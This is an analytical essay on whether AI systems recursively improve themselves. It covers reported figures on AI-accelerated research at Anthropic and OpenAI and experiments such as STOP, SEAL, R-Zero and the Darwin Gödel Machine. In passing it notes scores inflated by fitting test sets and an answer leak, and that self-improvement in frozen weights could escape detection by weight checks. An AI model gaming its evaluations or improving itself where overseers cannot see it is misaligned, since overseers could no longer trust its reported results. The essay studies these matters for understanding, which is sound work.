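Whether the scientists are still the improver depends on what the AI does. Anthropic published several figures for its own laboratory on 4 June 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

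| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | More than 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
| Claude's next step judged better than a researcher's, where the researcher had gone off course | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

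Merged code is code that engineers have added to the company's shared codebase. Claude's share of it shows who writes the code but does not measure how much faster the laboratory improves, since 80 per cent of the lines may not be 80 per cent of the work.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines of code regardless of quality. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the rise still implies that coding agents more than doubled what individual researchers could do. Anthropic surveyed 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

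The speed test is better evidence of recursion, because every model gets the same task. Anthropic gives each Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the program run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Later Claude models do better on the test, and because faster training is useful for building the next model, they have got better at part of the improver's job. The test does not show how much of that skill came from earlier models' work rather than from people or extra computing power.

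Claude is not as good at choosing what to do. The comparison of next steps used 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and the judge was another Claude that could see how the session ended. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

In another experiment, Anthropic asked Claude agents how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers took about a week to close 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic's improver in mid-2026 was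 therefore a mixture of AI, which did much of the programming and experimenting, and people, who mostly set the direction.

None of these figures measures the pace of the laboratory as a whole, which METR studied in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the question and found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. The team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

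The size of the speed-up also depends on whether the boundary is drawn around the laboratory or around its researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers a doubling of the laboratory's overall pace of progress, which comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double that pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase in output needs 4 to 9 times as much labour. A doubling for the laboratory could therefore mean a much larger speed-up of its researchers' work.

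The doubling may have another explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, points out that the progress of OpenAI's models sped up by about the same factor in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived and before agents could do much research. Anthropic may have gained from the same kind of training a year later, in which case its progress would have sped up without much help from its own models.

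### What OpenAI's pretraining loss shows

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct next piece a probability of *p*, the loss on that piece is −log *p*. The average loss over many pieces is also called log-perplexity.

In November 2026, OpenAI published this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the data for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next piece of code rose by about 2 per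 cent a year before the change and 17 per cent a year after it.

OpenAI's people, models and computers together had therefore begun to produce better pretrained models much faster. Loss measures only the finished model, so the data do not show which of the three was responsible.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary human research could explain the change. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. gw offers this as the hypothesis to beat, not as an established fact. It fits the long flat stretch that came first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve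 is a measurement artefact, though he doubts it.

Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what a laboratory does. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI was therefore making progress that loss did not measure during the years when loss was flat.

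Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December on why loss breaks its earlier trend when two broader capability measures do not. The METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output. The size of the acceleration therefore depends on which product one measures, even if the "self" is defined as the whole laboratory.

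### Should automated research be called RSI?

Burtsev argues that a research system, which may include people and laboratories as well as computers, should count as recursively self-improving, at least when the feedback is strong enough. The important quantity in his model is how much of the AI's contribution reaches the next system, and this need not depend on the AI working alone. A laboratory whose staff quickly check and use the AI's results can have stronger feedback than one where the AI works unsupervised but most of its results fail evaluation.

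Anthropic makes a related argument but does not use the name for its present work. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, people could spend nearly all their time choosing them and leave the rest of the research to Claude. Each person would then direct far more research, and the gains could compound.

One objection is that no system in such a laboratory improves itself, since a model helps to train another model and then goes out of use. Another objection is that the wide definition covers too much. Engineers have long used computers to design faster computers, and then used those to design the next ones. If that is RSI, then RSI existed decades before 2015, when Yampolskiy knew of no working example. His classification is also meant for software, and a laboratory is mostly not software.

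The feedback may also be weak. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks that METR's findings on Anthropic are strong evidence for the first stage, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still weaken the second. A laboratory can therefore speed up once without continuing to accelerate. This is a good reason not to predict an intelligence explosion from a single doubling, but a weaker reason to deny that the process is recursive self-improvement, since an improver can get better while its gains shrink.

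The objection about computers that design computers is harder to answer, but it can be met by looking at who does the improving. Engineers did the designing and used design software for calculations. If AI instead finds and tests most of the improvements, and each new model does this better with the same resources, "indirect RSI" fairly describes the laboratory, though the model still does not improve itself.

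Anthropic's safety policy can be applied without defining the self. As Cotra describes it, the company as a whole meets the policy's threshold if it progresses at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that it already had.

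## Do the categories fit changes to a model's weights?

Yampolskiy wrote his categories for software that rewrites its own source code, but training a language model changes its weights, not its code. Whether the categories fit depends on whether weights are part of the program or data it uses, and on who makes the changes, since the model itself usually doesn't.

### Data or program?

A neural network runs a short, fixed program. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds the results, applies a simple function, and passes the output to the next layer. The code may fill a few pages even when the model has billions of weights.

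Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is more than 1. If both weights are 0.6, it answers yes only when both inputs are 1. If both weights are 1.1, it answers yes when either input is 1. The code is the same, but the change in weights turns "and" into "or". A programmer could have made the same change by editing a line of code, so it is natural to treat the weights as a program that every training step rewrites. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) call a network's table of weights "its program" in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*.

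Weights can also reasonably be treated as data. Yampolskiy quotes Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If weights are like the writing on those sheets, a program that learns is not modifying itself, just as a word processor does not modify itself when it saves a letter.

The same text can be both data and program. A Python interpreter reads a script as data, but the person who wrote the script calls it a program. Weights are like the script because they determine what the network does with every later input, so it makes sense to count them as part of the system. Yampolskiy's second level includes genetic algorithms that "optimize software parameters", so he did not require a change to the code. Zhang and colleagues also say that a bare model would need to describe and modify its parameters and whatever executes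 them.

Even so, ordinary training is not self-modification. A separate program, the optimiser, works out how the model's error would change if each weight were slightly larger, and then adjusts the weight:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

Gradient descent updates a weight by subtracting the slope of the error times the learning rate. If a weight is 0.6, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.58. People write this rule, pick the learning rate and supply the data, and the optimiser rewrites the model.

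### Why the amount of change is a poor guide

Yampolskiy's measure, the degree to which software modifies itself, fails for weights. One training step can change nearly every weight in a model while the learning algorithm stays the same. Doubling the learning rate changes how the model learns, even though it changes no weights.

The amount of change also depends on what one counts. Many systems use low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Suppose one table in a model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. A rank-32 addition consists of two thin tables, with 262,144 numbers in total, which multiply together to give a full-sized table of corrections. Training sets only 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the original table holds and leaves that table unchanged, but adding the corrections alters almost every value the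 model uses in its place.

Three questions are more useful:

- Who chose the update, including its data, reward and settings?
- Did performance rise on held-out tasks?
- Did the rule for making updates change?

If people chose the update, as in ordinary training, the model has not modified itself. If the system chose the update but performance did not rise, it has modified itself without improving. If performance rose but the rule stayed the same, the change is weak self-improvement. A system that also finds a better rule has taken at least one step towards RSI. In real systems, people and models often share the choice, and only part of the rule may change.

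### A model that sets its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on programming exercises that it wrote for itself. In some exercises, the model is given a program and an input and must work out the output. In others, it is given a program and its output and must find a possible input, or is given examples of inputs and outputs and must write the program. Python runs each proposed program to find the right answer, then runs it again to check that the result is the same.

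The model earns a reward of 1 for solving an exercise correctly. It also earns a reward for proposing one, which depends on the fraction *s* of its own attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − *s*, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

An exercise that the model solves in two of eight attempts scores 0.75, and one that it solves in six scores 0.25, so the scoring favours exercises that the model can only just solve. The process started from a single program that returns its input, though the model had already been trained on a great deal of human text.

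When Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for code, its average score on separate coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although this training used only code. When they trained the general-purpose model of the same size, its score fell from 73.2 to 71.3 on one coding test and rose on two others.

The model chose its exercises and got better, but the researchers wrote the reward formulas and the learning algorithm, which did not change. This is weak self-improvement. One complication is that training also rewards the model for proposing useful exercises, so it may get better at teaching itself. One could test this by having an early and a late version write exercises for identical copies of the original model, then comparing how much the copies learn.

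### When self-training does harm

Running Python code can reveal errors in the Absolute Zero model's answers. R-Zero, a similar system for mathematics, has no such check, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls it "ungrounded" for this reason. In R-Zero, one model, the Questioner, writes questions, and another, the Solver, answers each of them several times. The system treats the most common answer as correct. If a fraction *p* of the answers agree with it, the Questioner's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, less a penalty for near-duplicate questions. If the Solver gives the same wrong answer in six of ten attempts, the Questioner's reward is 0.8 before any penalty, and training makes the Solver more likely to repeat the mistake.

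In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked in round 4, stayed close to that peak for a few rounds, and began to decline in round 9. The update rule was the same throughout. R-Zero improved itself early in the run and damaged itself later, so a level describes a period of a system's operation better than it describes the system as a whole.

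Repeated training on a model's own output can also cause model collapse, in which performance gets worse and the model may lose what it learned from its original data. Rare features of that data tend to disappear first. Suppose a phrase appears in 1 per cent of documents, and a model reproduces that rate exactly. If it generates 100 documents, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them contains the phrase. A successor trained only on documents without the phrase may never use it, and later generations can lose other phrases in the same way.

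Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a successor that exactly reproduces its predecessor's output is no better than its predecessor. If chance or filtering makes the successor different, it may be better or worse. An independent check, such as one done with Python, steers the changes toward improvement. Self-training can still work without such a check, and *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) notes that self-training has a long record of success with large collections of unlabelled data.

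The most common advice for avoiding model collapse is to keep real data in the training mixture. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes severe collapse when each model learns only from the previous one, and cites proofs that mixing in clean data reduces it for many kinds of statistical model. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports an analysis of linear regression, which is much simpler than a language model, in which adding synthetic data to the real data prevented collapse, while replacing the old data raised the error. The survey also reports that, in some regression settings, even a small constant share of synthetic data does harm in the long run. Both findings may hold, since real data could stop the error from growing without making more synthetic data useful.

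The share of real data can even shrink towards zero. In a simple model that Zenil and colleagues use, a share *α* of real data in one round leaves a fraction 1 − *α* of the original error. If the shares in successive rounds are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the remaining fraction after *n* rounds is:

½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … = 1/(*n* + 1)

The original error therefore eventually disappears. But if the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half of it remains however long the process continues. This calculation leaves out any errors that later rounds add.

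The amount of training in each round also matters. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), models learned from labels they had produced. With 50 passes through the data between rounds of labelling, one score for detecting emphasis in speech fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Limiting each round to 3 or 10 passes kept the process stable.

Wang and colleagues try to stop training before it does damage. After each round, they fit a small language model to that round's questions and answers, then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's. A small difference suggests that training on the new material would add little. In the R-Zero run, the difference reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked and six before it began to fall. They stop training when the difference stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds.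 However, the difference measures whether the material is new, not whether it is correct, so a model that began to write new kinds of nonsense could score well.

### A model that writes its own training data

SEAL gives a model more control over its updates. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tested whether it could learn facts from a passage well enough to answer questions without seeing the passage again. The method has two loops:

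1. The model reads a passage and writes several "self-edits". Here, each is a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. For each self-edit, a training program updates a copy of the model on those statements.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage from memory.
4. The outer loop trains the model to write more self-edits like the one whose copy did best.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
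|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own statements, after the outer loop | 47.0% |

The rise from 33.5 to 39.7 per cent came from adding data the model had written itself. The further rise to 47.0 per cent is more relevant to RSI because it came from the model learning to write better data for its own updates, which improved part of the process that improves the model.

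In another experiment, a smaller model solved visual puzzles after choosing its own training settings, such as the learning rate and whether to rotate or flip the examples. The test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each. Before the outer loop, 8 of the 40 self-edits (20 per cent) led to a correct answer, and afterwards 29 did (72.5 per cent). The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings people had found, and those settings scored 100 per cent.

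The outer loop never changed, and its returns diminished after two rounds, so SEAL belongs at the second level, like the program that tunes another program's mutation rate. The model also tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones.

The researchers also told the model what kind of data to write. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let a newer model write those instructions and choose important training settings. The best version, which could consult a record of good and bad past instructions, reached 45.1 per cent. It beat the original instruction to list implications, but a human instruction to rewrite the passage in different ways reached 50.3 per cent. The model's instructions also quickly became alike, so it stopped exploring. Cheong and colleagues still kept the basic learning method fixed and let the model choose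 only the data and settings for it.

### Changing weights and scaffold together

SIA, the system by Hebbar and colleagues, can change both an agent's scaffold and its model's weights. One language model, gpt-oss-120b, does the task. Another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a full record of the first model's attempts and chooses whether to rewrite the scaffold or train that model's weights. If it chooses training, it also picks the learning algorithm. In practice, it rewrote the scaffold until progress stalled and then trained the weights.

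| Task | Start | After scaffold changes | After weight changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 191 criminal charges | 13.5% correct | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speeding up a calculation used to predict protein structure | Score of 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data | Score of 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

These gains are large, but the 70.1 per cent is not a held-out score. During weight training, the model wrote programs to classify the cases, and the reward came from running those programs on the test cases, so some of the gain may come from fitting that set. The comparison also has no run with weight changes alone, so it doesn't show how much the scaffold changes contributed to the final scores.

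Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the updates to gpt-oss-120b's weights. If the system is gpt-oss-120b alone, another model improved it, but if it is the whole of SIA, it improved itself, with people supplying the task and the scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also picked a different learning algorithm for each of the three tasks. Its own weights never changed, so nothing made it better at choosing, although the switch between algorithms might look like a change in SIA's rule for making updates. Hebbar and colleagues propose training the chooser on the results of many tasks, which they say would create "a genuinely recursive structure", so by their own account the present system falls short of RSI.

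| System | Who chose the update? | Did performance rise? | Did the rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | People | Usually | No |
| Absolute Zero | The model chose the exercises | Yes, overall | No, but the model also trained at setting exercises |
| R-Zero | The models chose the questions and answers | At first, then it fell | No, but the Questioner also trained at setting questions |
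| SEAL | The model wrote the data or chose the settings | Yes | The model's part improved, but the outer loop did not change |
| SIA | A second model | Yes, though one score is not held out | No, the second model stayed the same |

### Networks that change their own learning rule

In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber proposed a more radical design, the self-referential network, in which the weights also determine how the weights change. In an ordinary network, a fixed algorithm does this. For example, one of the weights might be the network's learning rate. If an update raises it from 0.1 to 0.2, the next update will be twice as large as it would have been, and it may change the learning rate again.

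Irie and colleagues built a modern version. For every input, its table of weights *W* produces an answer, a learning rate *r* and two lists of numbers, a key and a query. Feeding the key *k* back through *W* gives the value that the network currently associates with it, *v*_old. Feeding the query through *W* gives a replacement, *v*_new. Leaving out some scaling functions, the update is:

*W*_next = *W* + *r*(*v*_new − *v*_old) ⊗ *k*

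The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a table of corrections the same size as *W*. Because *W* produces the key, the query and the learning rate, each update affects how the network makes the next one.

Irie and colleagues compared this network with a similar one in which a fixed set of weights controls the updates. When both had to learn new categories of photograph from five examples per category, the self-referential network was right 61.4 per cent of the time and the other 62.7 per cent. When the task changed without warning from handwritten characters to photographs, the self-referential network did better, scoring 53.3 per cent on the photographs against 50.4. Its ability to change how it adapts seems to have helped it adjust to the new task, though the advantage was small.

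If RSI means getting better at getting better, such a network might qualify after a few dozen images, because it can improve its way of learning within a sequence. But it loses these gains when the next test sequence starts again from the same table of weights, which gradient descent found beforehand. The form of the update equation never changes. As in ordinary training, only the outside optimiser produces improvements that last from one sequence to the next.

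Letting a network control its own updates can also make it unstable. With a learning rate of 2.5, for example, each correction overshoots, so an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25. *Nested Learning* describes an architecture called Hope, which combines a self-modifying part with a larger memory that learns by simpler rules. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the self-modifying part to images, and has to limit the size of that part's updates to keep it stable.

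*Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) shows that a network can modify and improve itself without changing its weights. A large enough network with fixed weights can store another network's changing weights in its memory and update them there. In principle, a language model with frozen weights could therefore improve how it learns while it reads a long prompt, and checking only for changed weights would not detect this.

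Kirsch and Schmidhuber also tried to remove the outside optimiser. They start with a random self-referential network, let it modify itself, and save the resulting versions. Versions that score better get more time to run and modify themselves further. On a simple choice between two options, the method worked no better than making random changes and keeping the best. On the harder task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, it improved faster than random changes did, which suggests that it was also selecting networks that were better at modifying themselves. They leave open whether the selection procedure is itself an optimiser. If it is, the system still has a top layer that people wrote and that never improves.

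## Do the categories fit changes to prompts and scaffolds?

An agent can reword its prompt, save notes and procedures, or rewrite the code that runs it without changing its model's weights. The 2015 terms best fit changes to the code, because it is source code in the ordinary sense. They can also fit changes to prompts and notes, but only if those changes outlast the current task.

### What an agent can edit

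Zhang, Yuan and Zhang sort self-improving systems by the layer they modify, which can be the weights, the prompt, memory and skills, or the scaffold's code.

The prompt layer includes the standing instructions that the model receives with every task. Memory holds what the agent has saved from earlier tasks, such as a note that a certain website shows its prices only after login. A skill is a reusable procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* distinguishes skills that act on a task, such as filling in a tax form, from skills that act on the agent itself, such as finding and deleting notes that have never helped. Skills that act on the agent are part of the improver.

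The scaffold's control code is an ordinary program, often in Python. Replacing its search method changes its algorithm, unlike renaming its variables.

The layer does not determine the level, since a change to any layer can have any of three effects:

| Layer | No better | Better at its tasks | Better at improving itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Rewording that makes no difference | Instruction to check units | Better instructions for proposing changes |
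| Memory and skills | Note that the agent never uses | Procedure for converting currencies | Procedure for finding the cause of repeated failures |
| Control code | Renamed variables | Second attempt after a tool fails | More reliable test of proposed changes |

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang call the code the most fundamental layer. But the third level, recursive self-improvement, depends on whether the system gets better at improving itself, so adding one sentence to a prompt could matter more than adding a thousand lines of code.

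### Prompts as programs

A prompt works like a program that the model interprets. A language model given the instruction "give every price in euros" usually follows it, and replacing "euros" with "dollars" changes the model's behaviour much as editing a line of code changes a program's.

A programmer can prove that renaming a variable in a Python program doesn't change the result, because the interpreter follows fixed rules. Nobody can prove this about a reworded prompt, because two sentences that mean the same to a person may lead a model to different answers, and only testing can show whether they do. Yampolskiy's first level, in which the code looks different but the algorithm stays the same, therefore has no exact counterpart among prompts. The nearest equivalent is a rewording that brings no measurable gain.

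Replacing the model can also change the effect of a prompt, or of control code that relies on the model, even if neither is edited. For example, a tool that improves one model's results may worsen another's. A scaffold change that improves results with one model therefore has to be tested with others before it can be called a general improvement.

### Has the agent changed, or only its answer?

Suppose an agent summarises a report, rereads its summary and corrects two wrong figures. This improves the summary but doesn't change the agent, which will probably make similar mistakes in its next summary. If the agent instead adds "compare every figure with the source" to its standing instructions, it has changed itself.

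In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) do not count the corrected summary as a lasting improvement to the agent, even if someone keeps it, unless the correction also changes something reusable, such as the weights or the scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* similarly separates an agent's lasting configuration from its temporary state, such as its current plan, which the agent usually discards when the task ends.

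We can test whether a change persists by starting a new task in a fresh session and checking that the change is still there and still affects what the agent does. Checking for an effect matters because an agent may save a note and never look at it again. A saved answer can also become part of the agent if the agent consults it when a similar question comes up.

The test is harder to apply to an assistant that runs for months in a single session. It may carry lessons from one task to the next in its working memory without saving them. It seems reasonable to count these lessons as changes to the agent for as long as they last, since saved changes may not be permanent either.

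Yampolskiy gives no such test, presumably because edited source code normally stays edited. Some older self-modifying programs would fail it. The Linux kernel, for example, patches only the copy of itself in memory, so the changes disappear at shutdown and it has to make them again at the next start. But we need the test for agents, because everything a model reads or writes during a task affects what it does next, and every conversation would otherwise count as self-modification.

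### One agent, three changes

Suppose an agent answers questions about company accounts. Its developers score each version on 1,000 held-out questions, and the agent uses a different set to choose its changes. The first version scores 50 per cent.

The agent first rewords its prompt, and its score stays at 50 per cent, so this is self-modification without improvement. The new prompt may still have changed individual answers, for instance by correcting 30 and spoiling 30 others.

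Next, the agent adds a step to its control code that recalculates every total before it answers. Its score rises to 58 per cent, a gain too large to attribute to chance with this many questions. It then tries 40 more changes, and none of them helps. This is weak self-improvement, because the agent proposed all these changes in the same way.

Finally, the agent rewrites the instructions it uses to propose changes. Instead of reading one wrong answer and suggesting a fix, it will now sort its last 100 wrong answers by cause and suggest a fix for the most common cause. Its score is still 58 per cent, since it doesn't use these instructions to answer questions. So far, this is only a self-modification, though it could turn out to be a step towards RSI.

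To find out, the developers could make two copies of the 58 per cent agent, one with the old instructions and one with the new. Both would use the same model and get the same amount of computation to improve themselves. Giving each copy 40 proposals would not make the comparison fair, because sorting 100 wrong answers takes more computation than reading one. Liu and colleagues make the same point about comparisons that match only the number of candidates.

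Suppose the developers repeat this five times, and the copies average 59 per cent with the old instructions and 64 per cent with the new. If runs with the same instructions have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3 points, so the 5-point lead is good evidence that the improver got better.

The new instructions might still have succeeded because of a hint about accounts, such as a reminder to look for currency conversions. Testing both sets of instructions on an agent that does different work would help to rule this out. The developers would also need another round, in which the better improver writes a third set of instructions. If these beat the second set in the same kind of test, the agent is getting better at improving itself.

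The agent's own score is a poor substitute for these tests. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems used score-based measures to choose which agent to modify, but these measures had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with the agents' long-term capacity for self-improvement. A measure that pools an agent's results with those of all its descendants had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 on two benchmarks.

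For example, suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and each of its two children solves 20. Agent B solves 27, and each of its two children solves 33. A solves more tasks than B, but when the results of each agent and its children are pooled, the success rate is 39 per cent for A and 52 per cent for B, so B looks like the better one to build on.

### STOP: an improver that rewrites itself

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) gave a code-improving program its own code to improve. The program, which they call an improver, receives another program, a way to score it and access to a language model. It prompts the model for several better versions, scores them and returns the best.

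Let *L* be the model, *Iₜ* the improver after *t* rounds and *û* the score for improvers. Each round is then:

*Iₜ* = *Iₜ₋₁*(*û*, *Iₜ₋₁*, *L*)

An improver's score *û* is the average score of the programs it produces. If it receives three programs and returns versions that score 50, 60 and 70 per cent, its own score is 60 per cent. STOP therefore measures skill at improving programs, whereas the accounts agent's score measured only its answers.

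The main experiment used a puzzle about strings of ten binary digits. A hidden rule selects some of the positions and labels each string by whether it has an odd or even number of 1s in those positions, but a few of the labels are wrong. A program has to learn to label new strings from the labelled ones. The model was not given this puzzle while rewriting the improver, so it could not write a solution into the improver's code.

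With GPT-4, the first improver scored about 61 per cent, and the average over five runs rose during the first three rounds. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it scored 65 per cent, but the average then fell. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained 3 per cent or more. Some of the changes GPT-3.5 proposed, such as replacing bits of text at random, did little harm to the short puzzle programs but damaged the improver.

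Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers from the GPT-4 runs, taken after four rounds, on five new tasks without changing it further.

| Task | With the first improver | With the improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network so that many links cross the divide | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The same puzzle with no wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
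| A puzzle about distances between strings | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

This is close to the comparison we need for the accounts agent, and it is good evidence that STOP can produce a better improver. It does not show what a typical run produces, because Zelikman and colleagues deliberately picked a good run. They also point out that an improver can get better at improving other programs without getting better at improving itself.

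They called the result "recursively self-improving code generation" and said it was not full RSI, because the language model never changed.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a complete coding agent rewrite its own code. The first agent consisted of a frozen model, one tool for running commands and one for editing files. Each round of the process has four steps:

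1. A selection rule picks an agent from an archive, which at first contains only the original.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the agent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The agent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

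The selection rule favours agents that score well and have few children. If an agent's success rate is *a* and it has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to:

1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves 40 per cent and has no children gets about 0.27, so the rule is nearly three times as likely to pick it. This gives weaker agents a chance to produce better descendants. In one run, two of the changes that led to the best agent lowered the score.

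After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python software, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. The first agent did about equally well on both, so the 50 tasks were probably not much easier. The best agent's score on them was probably too high because the researchers had used the same tasks to select it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) also reports an accidental leak of answers in the system's code, which may have inflated some scores.

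Many of the successful changes were simple. One let the agent view and replace part of a file instead of the whole file. Another made the agent try again if its proposed solution changed nothing except test files.

To see which parts of the design mattered, Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the full system with three restricted versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
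| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row is the most relevant to RSI. That version shows weak self-improvement, because the agents got better at programming but the original agent made every change. The full system scored about 10 points higher on both benchmarks. On SWE-bench, 51.3 per cent of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent in the second-row version. Both results suggest that later agents were better at modifying agents.

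The comparison is not conclusive, because some of the extra gain may have come from extra computation. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run in which the original agent made every change cost about $10,000. A more direct test would give the first and last agents the same code to improve and the same budget.

### Goals, verifiers and other fixed parts

STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine left different parts of the improver open to change:

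| Part | STOP | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Fixed | Fixed |
| Code that makes the changes | Editable | Editable |
| Way of proposing changes | Editable | Fixed |
| Way of choosing which version to build on | Editable | Fixed |
| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |

The Darwin Gödel Machine came later, but more of its improver was fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made its way of proposing changes editable too. In *Hyperagents*, they note that the original could still get better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a programming task.

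Yampolskiy left open whether an RSI system's goals and verifier must stay the same in every version. He compared parts that stay the same to stretches of DNA that related species share.

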